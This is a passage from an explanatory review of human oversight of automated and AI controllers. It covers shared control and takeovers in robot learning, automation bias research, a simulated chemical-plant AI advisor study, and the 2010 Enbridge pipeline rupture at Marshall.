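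$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{push}) = \frac{4 \times 0.5}{4 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

A second push of the same kind raises the belief to 94%. A designer might set $a = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the belief in the likelier socket. Then $a$ rises from 0 to 0.6 after the first push and to 0.88 after the second, so the controller does more of the alignment as the operator's intention becomes clearer.

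This works only if the operator's goal is on the controller's list. If the operator wants a third socket, further to the left, the controller still counts each push as evidence for the left socket. It assigns that socket a high probability and moves toward it, and the operator has to resist with 12% of the authority. Farhadi and colleagues note that probabilistic methods depend heavily on the accuracy of their models and initial beliefs, and that methods based on deep learning perform poorly on intentions outside their training data.

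Blending can also fail when the controller knows the goal perfectly well. Imagine a machine driving towards an obstacle, with the goal directly behind it. The operator steers left at one unit of speed and the controller steers right at one unit. Either route would be safe. With $a = 0.5$, the sideways command is

$$0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times (+1) = 0,$$

and the machine drives straight into the obstacle. With $a = 0.4$ it drifts left at a fifth of the speed the operator asked for, which may not be enough to clear the obstacle. Being surer of the goal doesn't help, because the two disagree about the route. It can even do harm, since $a$ may pass through 0.5 as it climbs.

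A learned controller can make the same mistake on its own. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a window panel that jams in its opening. Pivoting the panel either left or right may free it. Common types of learned controller tend to average the two pivots into a smooth movement that does neither and can tighten the jam.

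Blending seems reasonable where every command between two good commands is also good. If the operator commands a 2% cut in steam and the controller a 4% cut, a 3% cut will probably do no harm. Blending is a poor choice where the options are distinct, as when the operator wants a valve shut and blending would leave it half open. Farhadi and colleagues also describe designs that avoid averaging by dividing the work, for example by letting the person position the robot's hand while the controller sets its orientation or grip.

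### Taking over without a jolt

A full takeover avoids averaging, but it makes the handover difficult. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on a pair of robot arms with human-like hands, which the operator controls with gloves that track finger movements. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open and at rest, an ordinary takeover makes the robot immediately copy the open hand and drop the drill.

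Li and colleagues made the robot follow the change in the operator's hand since the takeover, instead of its absolute position. If $v$ is the position of a fingertip relative to the wrist and $t_0$ is the moment of takeover, the robot tries to satisfy

$$v_{\text{robot}}(t) - v_{\text{robot}}(t_0) = v_{\text{operator}}(t) - v_{\text{operator}}(t_0).$$

At $t_0$ both sides are zero, so the robot's hand stays where it is until the operator moves. (The full method also protects pinch grips and keeps the fingers from colliding.) Control rooms have long used a similar technique called bumpless transfer. When an ordinary control loop switches from manual to automatic, its output starts from the valve's current position, so the valve doesn't jump.

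The researchers tested each method in 30 takeovers with the robot holding a drill and 30 with it holding a bread clip. Direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger, whereas the new method kept a stable grip nearly every time. The average jump in the hand command fell by 99.8% with the bread clip and by about 99% with the drill.

Operators also worked faster after the handover in a task that involved picking up small parts, averaging 42.8 seconds instead of 52.9. Across ten trials, they had to retry only one grasp, compared with eight under direct control. They were slightly worse at pressing the drill's trigger, which requires precision, and succeeded in 8 of 10 trials compared with 10 of 10 under direct control. Li and colleagues explain that the robot's fingers no longer matched the operator's exactly, and the operators had no sense of touch to guide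 them. Only two operators took part, so these differences are suggestive at best.

Blending did help with retraining in this study. Besides full takeover, the system offered a "copilot" mode, in which the controller stayed in charge and the operator added small corrections. The team retrained the robot on an hour of data from each mode, and copilot data generally gave better results across three tasks. They attribute this to copilot data staying closer to the situations the robot gets into by itself. That is a good reason to blend small corrections during training, but the scores measure the retrained robot's performance, so they don't show that operators had better control in copilot mode.

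*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) likewise adds the operator's correction to the command of an existing controller. If the controller is heading right and the operator wants to go left, the correction must outweigh the controller's command, and the design scales corrections by a factor of at most 1. In dangerous situations, the operator can instead declare the attempt a failure and force a reset.

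### How a robot learns from takeovers

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, the software also learns from an operator's demonstrations, corrections or takeovers. Recent work on robots usually starts from HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo, Charles Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar training loop.

1. **Demonstrations.** The operator steers the robot through the task a number of times with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves and turns in six directions. The system stores each step in a demonstration buffer.
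2. **Live policy.** A neural network called the policy starts to run the robot. It turns camera images, positions and forces into ten motion commands a second. A successful attempt earns a reward, and a failed one earns nothing.
3. **Takeover.** The operator watches and can hold down a button at any time. While the button is down, the operator's commands replace the policy's.
4. **Storage.** The system records what the robot sensed, which command it carried out, what reward followed and what it sensed next. According to Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, HIL-SERL stores corrections twice, in the demonstration buffer and in a second buffer that holds the robot's experience during training.
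5. **Update.** A learning program draws half of each training batch from each buffer, adjusts the policy, and sends the new version to the robot while training continues.

In the update, the program estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Leaving out some refinements, it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The policy then shifts towards actions with high values. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a situation three seconds before success is worth about 0.74, and one nine seconds before success about 0.40. Rewards therefore spread backwards from successful endings. A robot that fumbles at random almost never reaches a successful ending, which is why demonstrations and takeovers help so much at the start.

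Storing corrections twice gives them considerable weight. Suppose the operator corrects 3,000 of 60,000 training steps, or 5%, and the demonstration buffer began with 2,000 steps. Corrections then make up 60% of the demonstration buffer and 5% of the other buffer. Since half of each training batch comes from each buffer, corrections account for 32.5% of the batch. If the system stored them only in the other buffer, as Jin and colleagues do, they would account for 2.5%.

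The operator thus influences both the current attempt and the robot's later behaviour. Because the robot uses reinforcement learning, it can learn that a correction led to failure or that a faster movement would also have worked, whereas imitation learning would treat the operator's action as the right answer.

### A connector and a window

Stranghöner and colleagues tested their SHaRe-RL system on a real robot arm that inserted industrial electrical connectors. Jin and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a window panel by suction and fit it into a wall opening. The panel started on a rack in the easier version of the task and in a random position on the ground in the harder one.

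| | Stranghöner and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real arm in a laboratory | Simulation |
| Clearance | 0.2–0.4 mm | 2 mm on each side |
| Demonstrations | 20 | 50 |
| Training with the operator | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Success afterwards, with no operator | 100% of 20 attempts | 100% of 100 attempts in both versions |
| Success of HIL-SERL in the same study | 65% | 92% (rack), 82% (ground) |
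| Success of the new system when trained without takeovers | 45% | 87% (rack), 76% (ground) |
| Time under takeover | Fell to zero by the end | 12 minutes (rack), 15 minutes (ground) |
| Limit on contact force | 30 N in free movement, settling at 5 N in contact | None |

Takeovers clearly helped in both studies, but they were not enough by themselves, since HIL-SERL also had them and did worse than SHaRe-RL. SHaRe-RL's advantage came largely from structure engineers supplied. Fixed routines handled the approach and the final steps, and the robot learned only the fine alignment, along three axes instead of six.

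Jin and colleagues' robot chose a full second of movement at a time instead of a single command. An attempt lasts up to a minute, so learning from a success means assigning credit across at most 60 decisions instead of 600. When the team returned to single commands but kept the takeovers, the success rate in the rack version fell to 53%.

SHaRe-RL was also faster than the people it learned from. It inserted a connector in 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 for the human expert, because it aligned several axes at once, while people using a SpaceMouse tended to align them one at a time. A version that only imitated the operator succeeded 80% of the time and took 7.4 seconds.

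The perfect scores call for some caution because twenty successes in twenty attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and Stranghöner and colleagues say that this kind of assembly demands near-zero failure. They ran each method twice, while Jin and colleagues report one training session per method, with one operator, because repeated sessions would mix differences between methods with changes in the operator's timing and fatigue. Such changes could also explain some of the gap between methods in the rack version, where HIL-SERL needed 20 minutes of takeover and Jin and colleagues' own system needed 12.

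 The force limit in SHaRe-RL protects the part and the robot even when the operator reacts late. The limit shrinks as the measured contact force $F$ grows:

$$F_{\text{limit}} = \left[\alpha_{\min} + (1-\alpha_{\min})\,e^{-|F|/\theta}\right] F_{\max}$$

With $F_{\max}$ at 30 N, the engineers choose $\theta$ so that the bracket equals one sixth when the force is 5 N. The force then settles at 5 N, unless the limit falls so steeply that the force swings back and forth. When Stranghöner and colleagues commanded the arm to push against a rigid stop with 20 N, the force settled to within 1 N of the target in 0.3 seconds on average. Jin and colleagues list force and velocity limits among the safeguards a physical version of their system would need.

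### Treating a takeover as a penalty

HIL-SERL learns mostly from what the operator does after taking over. RLIF, a 2024 method from Jianlan Luo and colleagues, learns from the takeover itself. Lin and colleagues explain that RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so it doesn't require the operator's corrections to be close to ideal.

If the penalty for a takeover is −1, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, a situation 20 steps before a takeover is worth about −0.82, and one 200 steps before it about −0.13. The policy learns to avoid situations that tend to end in takeovers, even if the operator's driving was clumsy.

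This makes the operator's attention part of the training signal. Avoiding takeovers means avoiding mistakes only if the operator notices them. If the operator looks away for ten minutes, the method counts that time as acceptable performance. In a working plant, the method is also likely to count acceptable performance as a mistake, because operators switch loops to manual for maintenance or tests unrelated to the controller's performance. To learn from its takeover logs, a plant would have to record the reason for each takeover.

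The timing of the penalty also affects what the robot learns. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots by XPENG Robotics and several universities, divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage, in which the task moves forward again. Operators often hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back during adaptation, so the method places a penalty of −500 at the end of that stage instead of at the start of the takeover. Each ordinary step costs −1. If adaptation takes 50 steps and recovery takes 200, the start of the takeover has a value of roughly −750 and the start of recovery roughly −200. The robot therefore learns to favor the recovery over the hesitant movements that came before it.

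### Who decides when a person steps in

In DAgger, the 2011 method behind much of this work, an expert gives the right action for situations that the learner's own actions led to. Its successors differ in who decides when the expert acts. In HG-DAgger (2019), the operator decides when to take over, and so has to watch constantly. HIL-SERL, SHaRe-RL and the window study work the same way.

ThriftyDAgger uses a rule to decide when the operator should take over. The robot requests help when its situation is novel, meaning unlike its training data, or risky, meaning likely to end in failure. Disagreement among several models is one way to estimate novelty. The operator can do other work between requests, but depends on the robot to detect its own problems. If the robot makes a confident mistake in a situation that looks familiar, it sends no request.

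UniIntervene++ uses a learned agent to choose among the robot's policy and two automated helpers. One helper steers the arm back towards a path from a successful demonstration, and the other carries out a scripted plan based on the estimated positions of objects. The agent learns the value of each option, with a small penalty for using the helpers, and regularly runs the policy unaided to measure how well it now performs. The agent does not decide when a person steps in, and the operator can take over at any time through a separate safety override.

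Lin and colleagues compared the method with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. Average success was 89.67%, against 83.67% for HIL-SERL, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 54.03% to 0.77%. But the robot needed about as much help as with HIL-SERL. People and automated helpers together controlled 56.04% of the steps, with software supplying nearly all of the help. Much of that help came from the scripted plan, and success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers removed it.

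### How many operators would ten robots need?

Suppose ten robots each ask for help four times an hour, and each request takes three minutes. The work comes to

$$10 \times 4 \times 3 = 120 \text{ operator-minutes an hour},$$

which would occupy two operators every minute of their shift. Even that is too few, because requests don't arrive neatly one after another. If they arrive at random and vary in length, two operators fall further and further behind. A standard queueing formula suggests that with three operators about 44% of requests would have to wait, for three minutes on average. With four, about 17% would wait, for a minute and a half on average.

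If one operator looked after all ten robots and spent half the shift on requests, each robot could ask for help only once an hour. This estimate leaves out the time the operator needs to work out what a robot was doing before it asked.

Takeover time is a poor guide to staffing when the operator decides when to step in. Jin and colleagues describe their 12 to 15 minutes of takeover as cumulative supervision, but the operator in the experiment had to watch one robot for the whole three hours to know when to take over. On that basis, ten robots would need ten operators, at least during training, even though 12 minutes of takeover per robot every three hours adds up to only 40 minutes an hour for all ten.

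### Do these designs keep people in control?

An operator who can replace the robot's commands at any moment must first notice trouble in time for that control to be useful. If the robot carries out ten commands a second, an operator who takes two seconds to see a problem and press the button lets 20 commands through. In an assembly cell, a force limit can provide protection during that delay. A slow chemical process gives the operator more time, but the signs of trouble may also be harder to see.

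The operator's view also matters. In the window study, the operator judged the situation only from the camera images and robot readings that the policy received, so anything hidden from the policy was also hidden from the operator. Liu and colleagues let the operator decide whether each attempt had succeeded, because a person standing nearby could see when a plug was only partly inserted, which their base camera could not show.

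Even a timely takeover may not go well. In *ROVE*, a supervisor had to pause the humanoid robot while a second person matched its posture, and even skilled operators hesitated at first. HG-DAgger, which trained the robot to imitate these takeovers, performed worse than the original policy on both tasks, and the robot often copied the operators' hesitation. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their correction data contains "panic-induced noise." A robot can usually stand still while someone gets ready, but a distillation column in an upset keeps changing, so its operator would have to adapt to being in control while recovering the process.

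Reinforcement learning can compensate for some bad corrections. Over three rounds of training, the method in *ROVE* raised the robot's success rate from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. This improves the robot's later performance but does not help an operator during a takeover that is going badly. Little is known about how much operators differ. Jin and colleagues used one operator for all demonstrations and takeovers and say they did not measure variation between people.

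Success rates don't show whether an operator would catch a robot's failure, because researchers usually measure them without letting operators intervene. Both Stranghöner et al. and Jin et al. tested their finished robots without any takeovers, so their 100% scores show only how well the robots work alone. A falling takeover rate is as ambiguous as the drop in interventions at Fadhili, and only a separate check of the robot's performance can show whether it has improved.

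To test oversight directly, researchers would introduce faults at moments the operator could not predict. They would count how many faults the operator caught, and record how long each takeover took and whether it prevented the failure. They would also count takeovers when the robot was doing nothing wrong, since an operator who interrupted constantly would catch every fault but make the robot useless. Lin and colleagues, Stranghöner and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues report none of these figures.

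## When do operators rely on AI too much?

Unlike the robot studies, psychology experiments have given people an automated aid, let it fail without warning, and recorded how they responded. Most participants have been students or other volunteers using simulators, so the results are better evidence of how over-reliance arises than of how common it is in working plants.

Much of this research concerns automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of making their own checks. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes the two errors it causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it against other information.

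Operators can make both errors on the distillation column. An operator makes an omission error by missing a steady rise in the pressure difference because the flooding warning does not go off. If a failed thermometer reads low, the decision aid may recommend more steam. The operator makes a commission error by adding the steam even though the neighbouring thermometers show that the column is hot.

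An operator who makes a wrong decision after wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so researchers test for bias by comparing people who have an aid with people who don't. In a flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, half of 80 student volunteers flew with an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), their response rate was far lower than that of the students who relied solely on their instruments. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) reports that aided participants looking for aircraft on conflicting paths were more accurate than unaided participants when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong.

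Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is right. Suppose operators decide correctly in a share $m$ of cases when they work alone, a share $g$ when the aid gives good advice, and a share $w$ when it gives wrong advice. If the aid is right in a share $r$ of cases, it improves the average decision only when

$$r\,g + (1-r)\,w > m, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r > \frac{m-w}{g-w}.$$

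In an invented example, operators score 80% without an AI aid, 95% when the aid is right and 40% when it is wrong. The aid must then be right about 73% of the time to break even. If it were right 90% of the time over a year, it would raise the operators' average score to 89.5%. If the same aid were right only half the time during an upset, their average in those hours would be 67.5%, which is worse than they would do without it.

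### Why people stop checking

One explanation is limited attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency, or checking automation too little, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. An operator who is starting a pump and talking to maintenance has little attention left for a controller that seems to be working well. According to earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise, people are also more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. That could be a problem with a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which moved valves in ways the operators had not thought of.

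People also learn to expect correct output. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, note that operators sometimes over-rely on automation because it worked properly for a long time before its first failure. This can be a fairly sensible response to experience. Suppose checking a recommendation takes 3 minutes, always reveals an error, and saves two hours of production if the recommendation was wrong. After $n$ right recommendations and no wrong ones, a simple statistical rule puts the chance that the next one is wrong at $1/(n+2)$. Checking is then worth the time only while

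$$\frac{120}{n+2} > 3,$$

which means until the operator has seen 38 right recommendations. Nobody in a control room does this sum, but many people probably behave as if they had.

The calculation wrongly treats all recommendations as equally reliable. If a recommendation made just after a feed change has a 30% chance of being wrong, a 3-minute check saves 36 minutes on average, no matter how accurate the aid has been in steady running. Operators need to know when the aid's past accuracy no longer predicts its current accuracy.

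A third explanation, for which the evidence is weaker, is that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 study by Kupfer and colleagues in which participants used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. Participants checked more when the researchers told them that the AI could make errors, but stressing their own responsibility made no significant difference. However, an operator who has to sign the shift log after a column has flooded bears far more responsibility than a participant who is reminded of it in an experiment.

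These causes probably operate together, but they call for different remedies. Training on accountability won't help an operator who is busy with four other tasks, and a lighter workload may not help one who has seen only good advice for a year. Adding a second operator doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because two people looking at the same wrong diagnosis are not independent checks. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

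### Training with failures

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin studied over-reliance with AutoCAMS, a simulator of a life support system. The system runs by itself, and participants watch it and intervene when they detect a fault. An automated aid warns them of faults and diagnoses the cause. Checking the aid takes time away from their other tasks.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 participants. During training, some experienced a diagnostic aid missing faults, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses later monitored the alarm function more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors.

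They had thus learned specifically that the alarm could miss faults. They watched for missed faults but did not become suspicious of a diagnosis once the alarm had sounded. This fits Lee and See's idea of specificity, in which trust applies to a particular function. A plant that wants operators to question wrong diagnoses probably has to include some in simulator training, because missed alarms alone won't teach operators to do so.

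Some people make commission errors because they never look at the readings that would show that the advice is wrong, while others look at the readings but discount them. Training people to open the right screens may help the first group but do little for the second. To tell the groups apart, researchers have to record which readings each participant looked at before acting, and a plant simulator could record this too.

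*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments that compared three aids, each taking over a different amount of the work, and examined how experience with an aid changes its effects. Participants showed complacency and automation bias with all three aids, but had problems returning to manual work only after using the most automated one. Failures of the aid also affected participants more than a run of correct output did, which is encouraging for anyone designing training.

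Parasuraman and Manzey nevertheless concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In the Berlin results, training with misses reduced one of the two errors, which is compatible with their conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate." The effect of this training may also wear off. Under the statistical rule above, an operator who has seen two wrong recommendations in training would keep checking until about the 118th recommendation instead of the 38th. After that, the operator would need the training again.

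Romeo and Conti describe a 2022 study by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. To avoid both problems, trainers would have to show operators which conditions cause the aid to fail, not just that it can fail.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

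Another remedy is to withhold the advice until the operator has formed a judgement. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, a separate study of time pressure with the same main title as the 2012 paper, found that an aid could reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Even so, people and aid together mostly performed worse than the aid alone, so the participants also failed to make full use of good advice.

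The studies in Romeo and Conti's review show mixed results for this remedy. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw the AI's suggestion before judging for themselves were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that in medical diagnosis, showing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall but made wrong answers more influential. When doctors judged first, some clung to their own view if the AI disagreed, and others trusted the AI too much later if it had agreed with them.

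Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept AI output: asking for their own decision first, making them wait for the suggestion, and showing it only on request. Together, these reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with adding explanations alone. Participants liked and trusted the more demanding designs less. Advice on request seems the most practical of the three for a control room during steady running. In an upset, a delay of a few seconds could matter, and operators who dislike a screen may stop opening it.

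### A simulated formaldehyde plant

The most detailed experiment with AI advice in a chemical control room used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues divided 92 volunteers equally into four groups with different alarm displays and guidance (*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, 2024). One group had procedures on a screen, and another had the same procedures plus AI advice. Two papers compare those two groups: *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) and *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024).

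Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering. Each worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump power in the meantime. In the third, a temperature controller failed and could not be fixed from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague worked on the fault.

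A probabilistic model of the process diagnosed the fault and recommended a range for each setting. A reinforcement-learning program then proposed an exact value, which appeared on the screen only if it was within that range. In the first scenario, the model's range for nitrogen flow was 4 to 7 m³ an hour and the program's value was 5.6.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues report the times below, apparently in seconds. Reaction time is the time to the first control action, such as switching a valve to manual, and response time is the time to the corrective adjustment.

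| | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction, scenario 1 | 276 | 107 | below 0.01 |
| Reaction, scenario 2 | 267 | 63 | below 0.01 |
| Reaction, scenario 3 | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| Response, scenario 1 | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| Response, scenario 2 | 361 | 155 | below 0.01 |
| Response, scenario 3 | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

The AI group clearly started to act sooner in the two tank scenarios, but in the third and most complex scenario the differences in timing could be due to chance. Acting sooner did not lead to noticeably safer outcomes. Abbas and colleagues found nearly the same overall mix of safe endings, air in the tank, plant shutdowns and overheated reactors in both groups. When alarms flooded in during the third scenario, the AI group became less accurate and reported a higher workload.

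Both papers conclude that AI advice lowered workload overall, but the statistical tests in Mietkiewicz and colleagues' paper give this only limited support. Of the six parts of the workload questionnaire, only frustration was significantly lower with AI, and the combined score did not differ significantly.

The evidence on situation awareness is more worrying. The researchers interrupted each scenario to ask participants what was happening, what they planned to do and what they expected to result, and the AI group scored significantly lower overall. Yet Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups when participants rated their own awareness afterwards. Perhaps the AI group understood less without noticing it, though the groups may also have been too small for the self-ratings to show a difference. Abbas and colleagues contradict themselves, reporting better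 situation awareness with AI in their abstract and conclusion but worse in their results and discussion.

It would be a mistake to count these papers as two confirmations of the same effect. Abbas and colleagues give a total of 47 participants but group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48, the total that Mietkiewicz and colleagues give. The simulator, the group sizes and the ethics approval number also match, so the papers almost certainly analyse the same experiment. (Neither fits the four equal groups in Amazu and colleagues' account, which would have had 23 people each.)

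A bigger limitation for studying over-reliance is that the researchers treated the AI's advice as optimal. Abbas and colleagues used the gap between a participant's settings and the AI's as a measure of performance, so someone who copied every number without reading anything else would have scored very well. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that over-reliance caused the loss of situation awareness. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show what participants would have done with bad advice. The closest test was the second scenario, where the AI first misidentified the faulty component and corrected itself after about ten seconds.

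Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants preferred the written procedures to the AI. Some of those who used the AI inadvertently skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem, even though its advice was correct.

### Situation awareness and skill after a failure

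Poor situation awareness may do little harm while the AI is right, but it becomes a problem when the AI fails and the operator has to work out the state of the plant from scratch. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, the meta-analysis by Onnasch and Wickens, pooled 18 experiments to examine this. It ranks automation by how much of each stage of a task is automated and by how far the automation extends from gathering information towards choosing and carrying out actions. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation but worse when the automation failed.

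This suggests that the four roles AI can have on the column can be roughly ranked by how much practice they give the operator. An operator who receives a purity estimate still has to diagnose the problem and choose an action, so they keep practising both. An operator who approves set points supplied by the AI practises neither, and may be slower to see what is wrong when the AI stops supplying them.

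Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute whether the trade-off holds in realistic control rooms. They reported no sign of it in a process-control experiment with professional operators, but Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect properly. Professional operators may well notice problems that students miss, because they know the plant and look at more than one display. But an experiment lasting hours or days cannot detect a decline that takes years, so even a convincing null result would not show whether the trade-off holds in long-term use.

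Operators who rely on AI lose manual skill more slowly than situation awareness, but they also take longer to regain it. They can recover situation awareness within minutes by studying the trends, but not the feel for how a column responds to a small change in steam. At Yokkaichi, where the fallback is manual control, regular manual shifts would preserve this skill, but the plant would lose the steam savings during those shifts. Operators could keep the savings by practicing on a simulator instead, and ENEOS and Yokogawa could presumably adapt the one used to train their controller.

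### Would experienced operators do better?

The results for other professions are not reassuring. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. Eleven of the studies were about health care. The other fields they list include national security, finance and public administration, but not process plants.

Experience gave only partial protection in several of these studies. Bond and colleagues (2018) asked 30 doctors to read electrocardiograms. Wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists made more commission errors, but omission errors were about equally common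 at all experience levels.

Other studies in the review found no automation bias. In Selten and colleagues (2023) and Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), people mainly followed advice that agreed with what they already believed. An operator who already suspects flooding may therefore accept a wrong flooding diagnosis mainly because it matches that suspicion, rather than because it comes from an AI. To separate these two causes, an experiment would need to include wrong advice that contradicts the operator's first guess as well as wrong advice that supports it.

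Operators follow a process for hours and can watch how it responds to their actions, whereas doctors usually judge one case at a time. Operators should therefore have more chances to catch a mistake, unless the process responds slowly or the AI controller hides the problem by compensating for it.

Experiments with industrial operators are scarce and small. Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, tested three experienced press-line operators from car manufacturing. They used a simulated control panel to respond to four faults, once with only warnings and error codes and once with causes, confidence cues and recommended actions. Apak reports that trust was steadier and situation awareness higher with the fuller display.

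Apak rightly describes the study, which had three participants, as exploratory and not generalisable. It also used the same faults with both displays, so the operators may have done better the second time because they had seen the faults before. Apak claims in the abstract that more automation reduces workload but makes operators slower and less accurate in unusual situations. However, the experiment compared two displays and did not vary the level of automation. The paper also does not describe any case in which the aid gave the operators wrong advice, which would show whether they relied on it too much.

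## When do operators rely on AI too little?

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Enbridge, a Canadian company, owned the pipeline, Line 6B, and ran it from a control centre in Edmonton. A leak alarm reached the control room within five minutes, but the staff did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours and restarted the pumps twice in that time. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), gives the sequence almost minute by minute.

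Enbridge's leak detector, the Material Balance System (MBS), was a physical model of the pipeline and used no machine learning. Engineers had given it the pipe's dimensions, elevations, valves and pump stations. It calculated the expected flow from live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density, and compared the result with the flow meters. If the difference was too large, it raised an alarm labelled "5-minute," "20-minute" or "2-hour"; the shortest time meant the largest leak.

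The model assumed that the pipe was full of liquid. Where the pressure falls too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap, which pipeline staff call column separation. The model then becomes unreliable and can report a leak where there is only a gap. But a real rupture also drains the pipe and leaves a gap, so the two look much alike on the screen.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

The pipe ruptured at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of pumping before a planned ten-hour shutdown. Three alarms about pressure and the pump station appeared almost at once, and by 6:03 the MBS had also raised a 5-minute alarm. The shift lead asked the analyst who interpreted MBS alarms about it, and the analyst attributed it to column separation. MBS alarms clear after any shutdown because the oil stops flowing, but when this one cleared, it seemed to confirm the analyst's explanation.

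The next shift took over at about 8 p.m. Its operator and one of its shift leads later said nobody had told them about the alarms. They started the pumps at 4:04 a.m., and another 5-minute alarm appeared eight minutes later. A second analyst also blamed column separation. Enbridge's rules required operators to shut the line down if they could not clear a column separation within ten minutes, but a colleague mentioned a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill a drained pipe. The shift lead estimated refilling would take 20 minutes, but the pumps ran for an hour.

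During that hour, the operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal that the line must have drained during the shutdown, "or else I'm leaking." Oil was entering the pipe at about 396,000 gallons an hour, yet the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons by the time staff stopped the pumps at 5:03.

At 6:35 the shift lead and the analyst phoned the on-call supervisor. The analyst called the alarm "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation, and the supervisor told them to try again. The second restart began at 7:20 and lasted half an hour. Many more alarms appeared during it, and the pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch. Before he went home, the operator told someone at the terminal, "Something about this feels wrong."

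The morning operator looked through the records and found the sudden pressure drop from the evening before. A shift lead then asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager didn't think so, partly because nobody had phoned to report oil, and he agreed to a third start. Residents had been phoning the emergency services about a strong smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but firefighters had looked for a gas leak and found none. At 11:17 a.m. a gas company worker phoned Enbridge to say that oil was running into a creek. The staff began closing valves within minutes.

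About 843,000 gallons escaped, 81% of which Enbridge had pumped into the broken pipe during the two restarts. The cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB adopted its report two years later.

### How "unreliable" became "false"

The staff relied too little on the leak detector, because they rejected a correct alarm, and too much on a colleague, the analyst. His instructions were to say that the software was unreliable during column separation and to leave the decision about starting the line to the operator. But the control room expected him to call each alarm "valid" or "false," words that did not appear in his instructions. So a warning that the model could not be trusted became an assurance that there was no leak. An unreliable model's alarm is weak evidence of a fault, but it isn't evidence that everything is fine.

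Staff also had other evidence against column separation. It usually occurs at high points, and the ground around Marshall is fairly flat. In the previous year, staff had attributed only three MBS alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. The NTSB concluded that staff gave the analyst's mistaken interpretation more weight than reliable signs of a leak, such as zero pressure.

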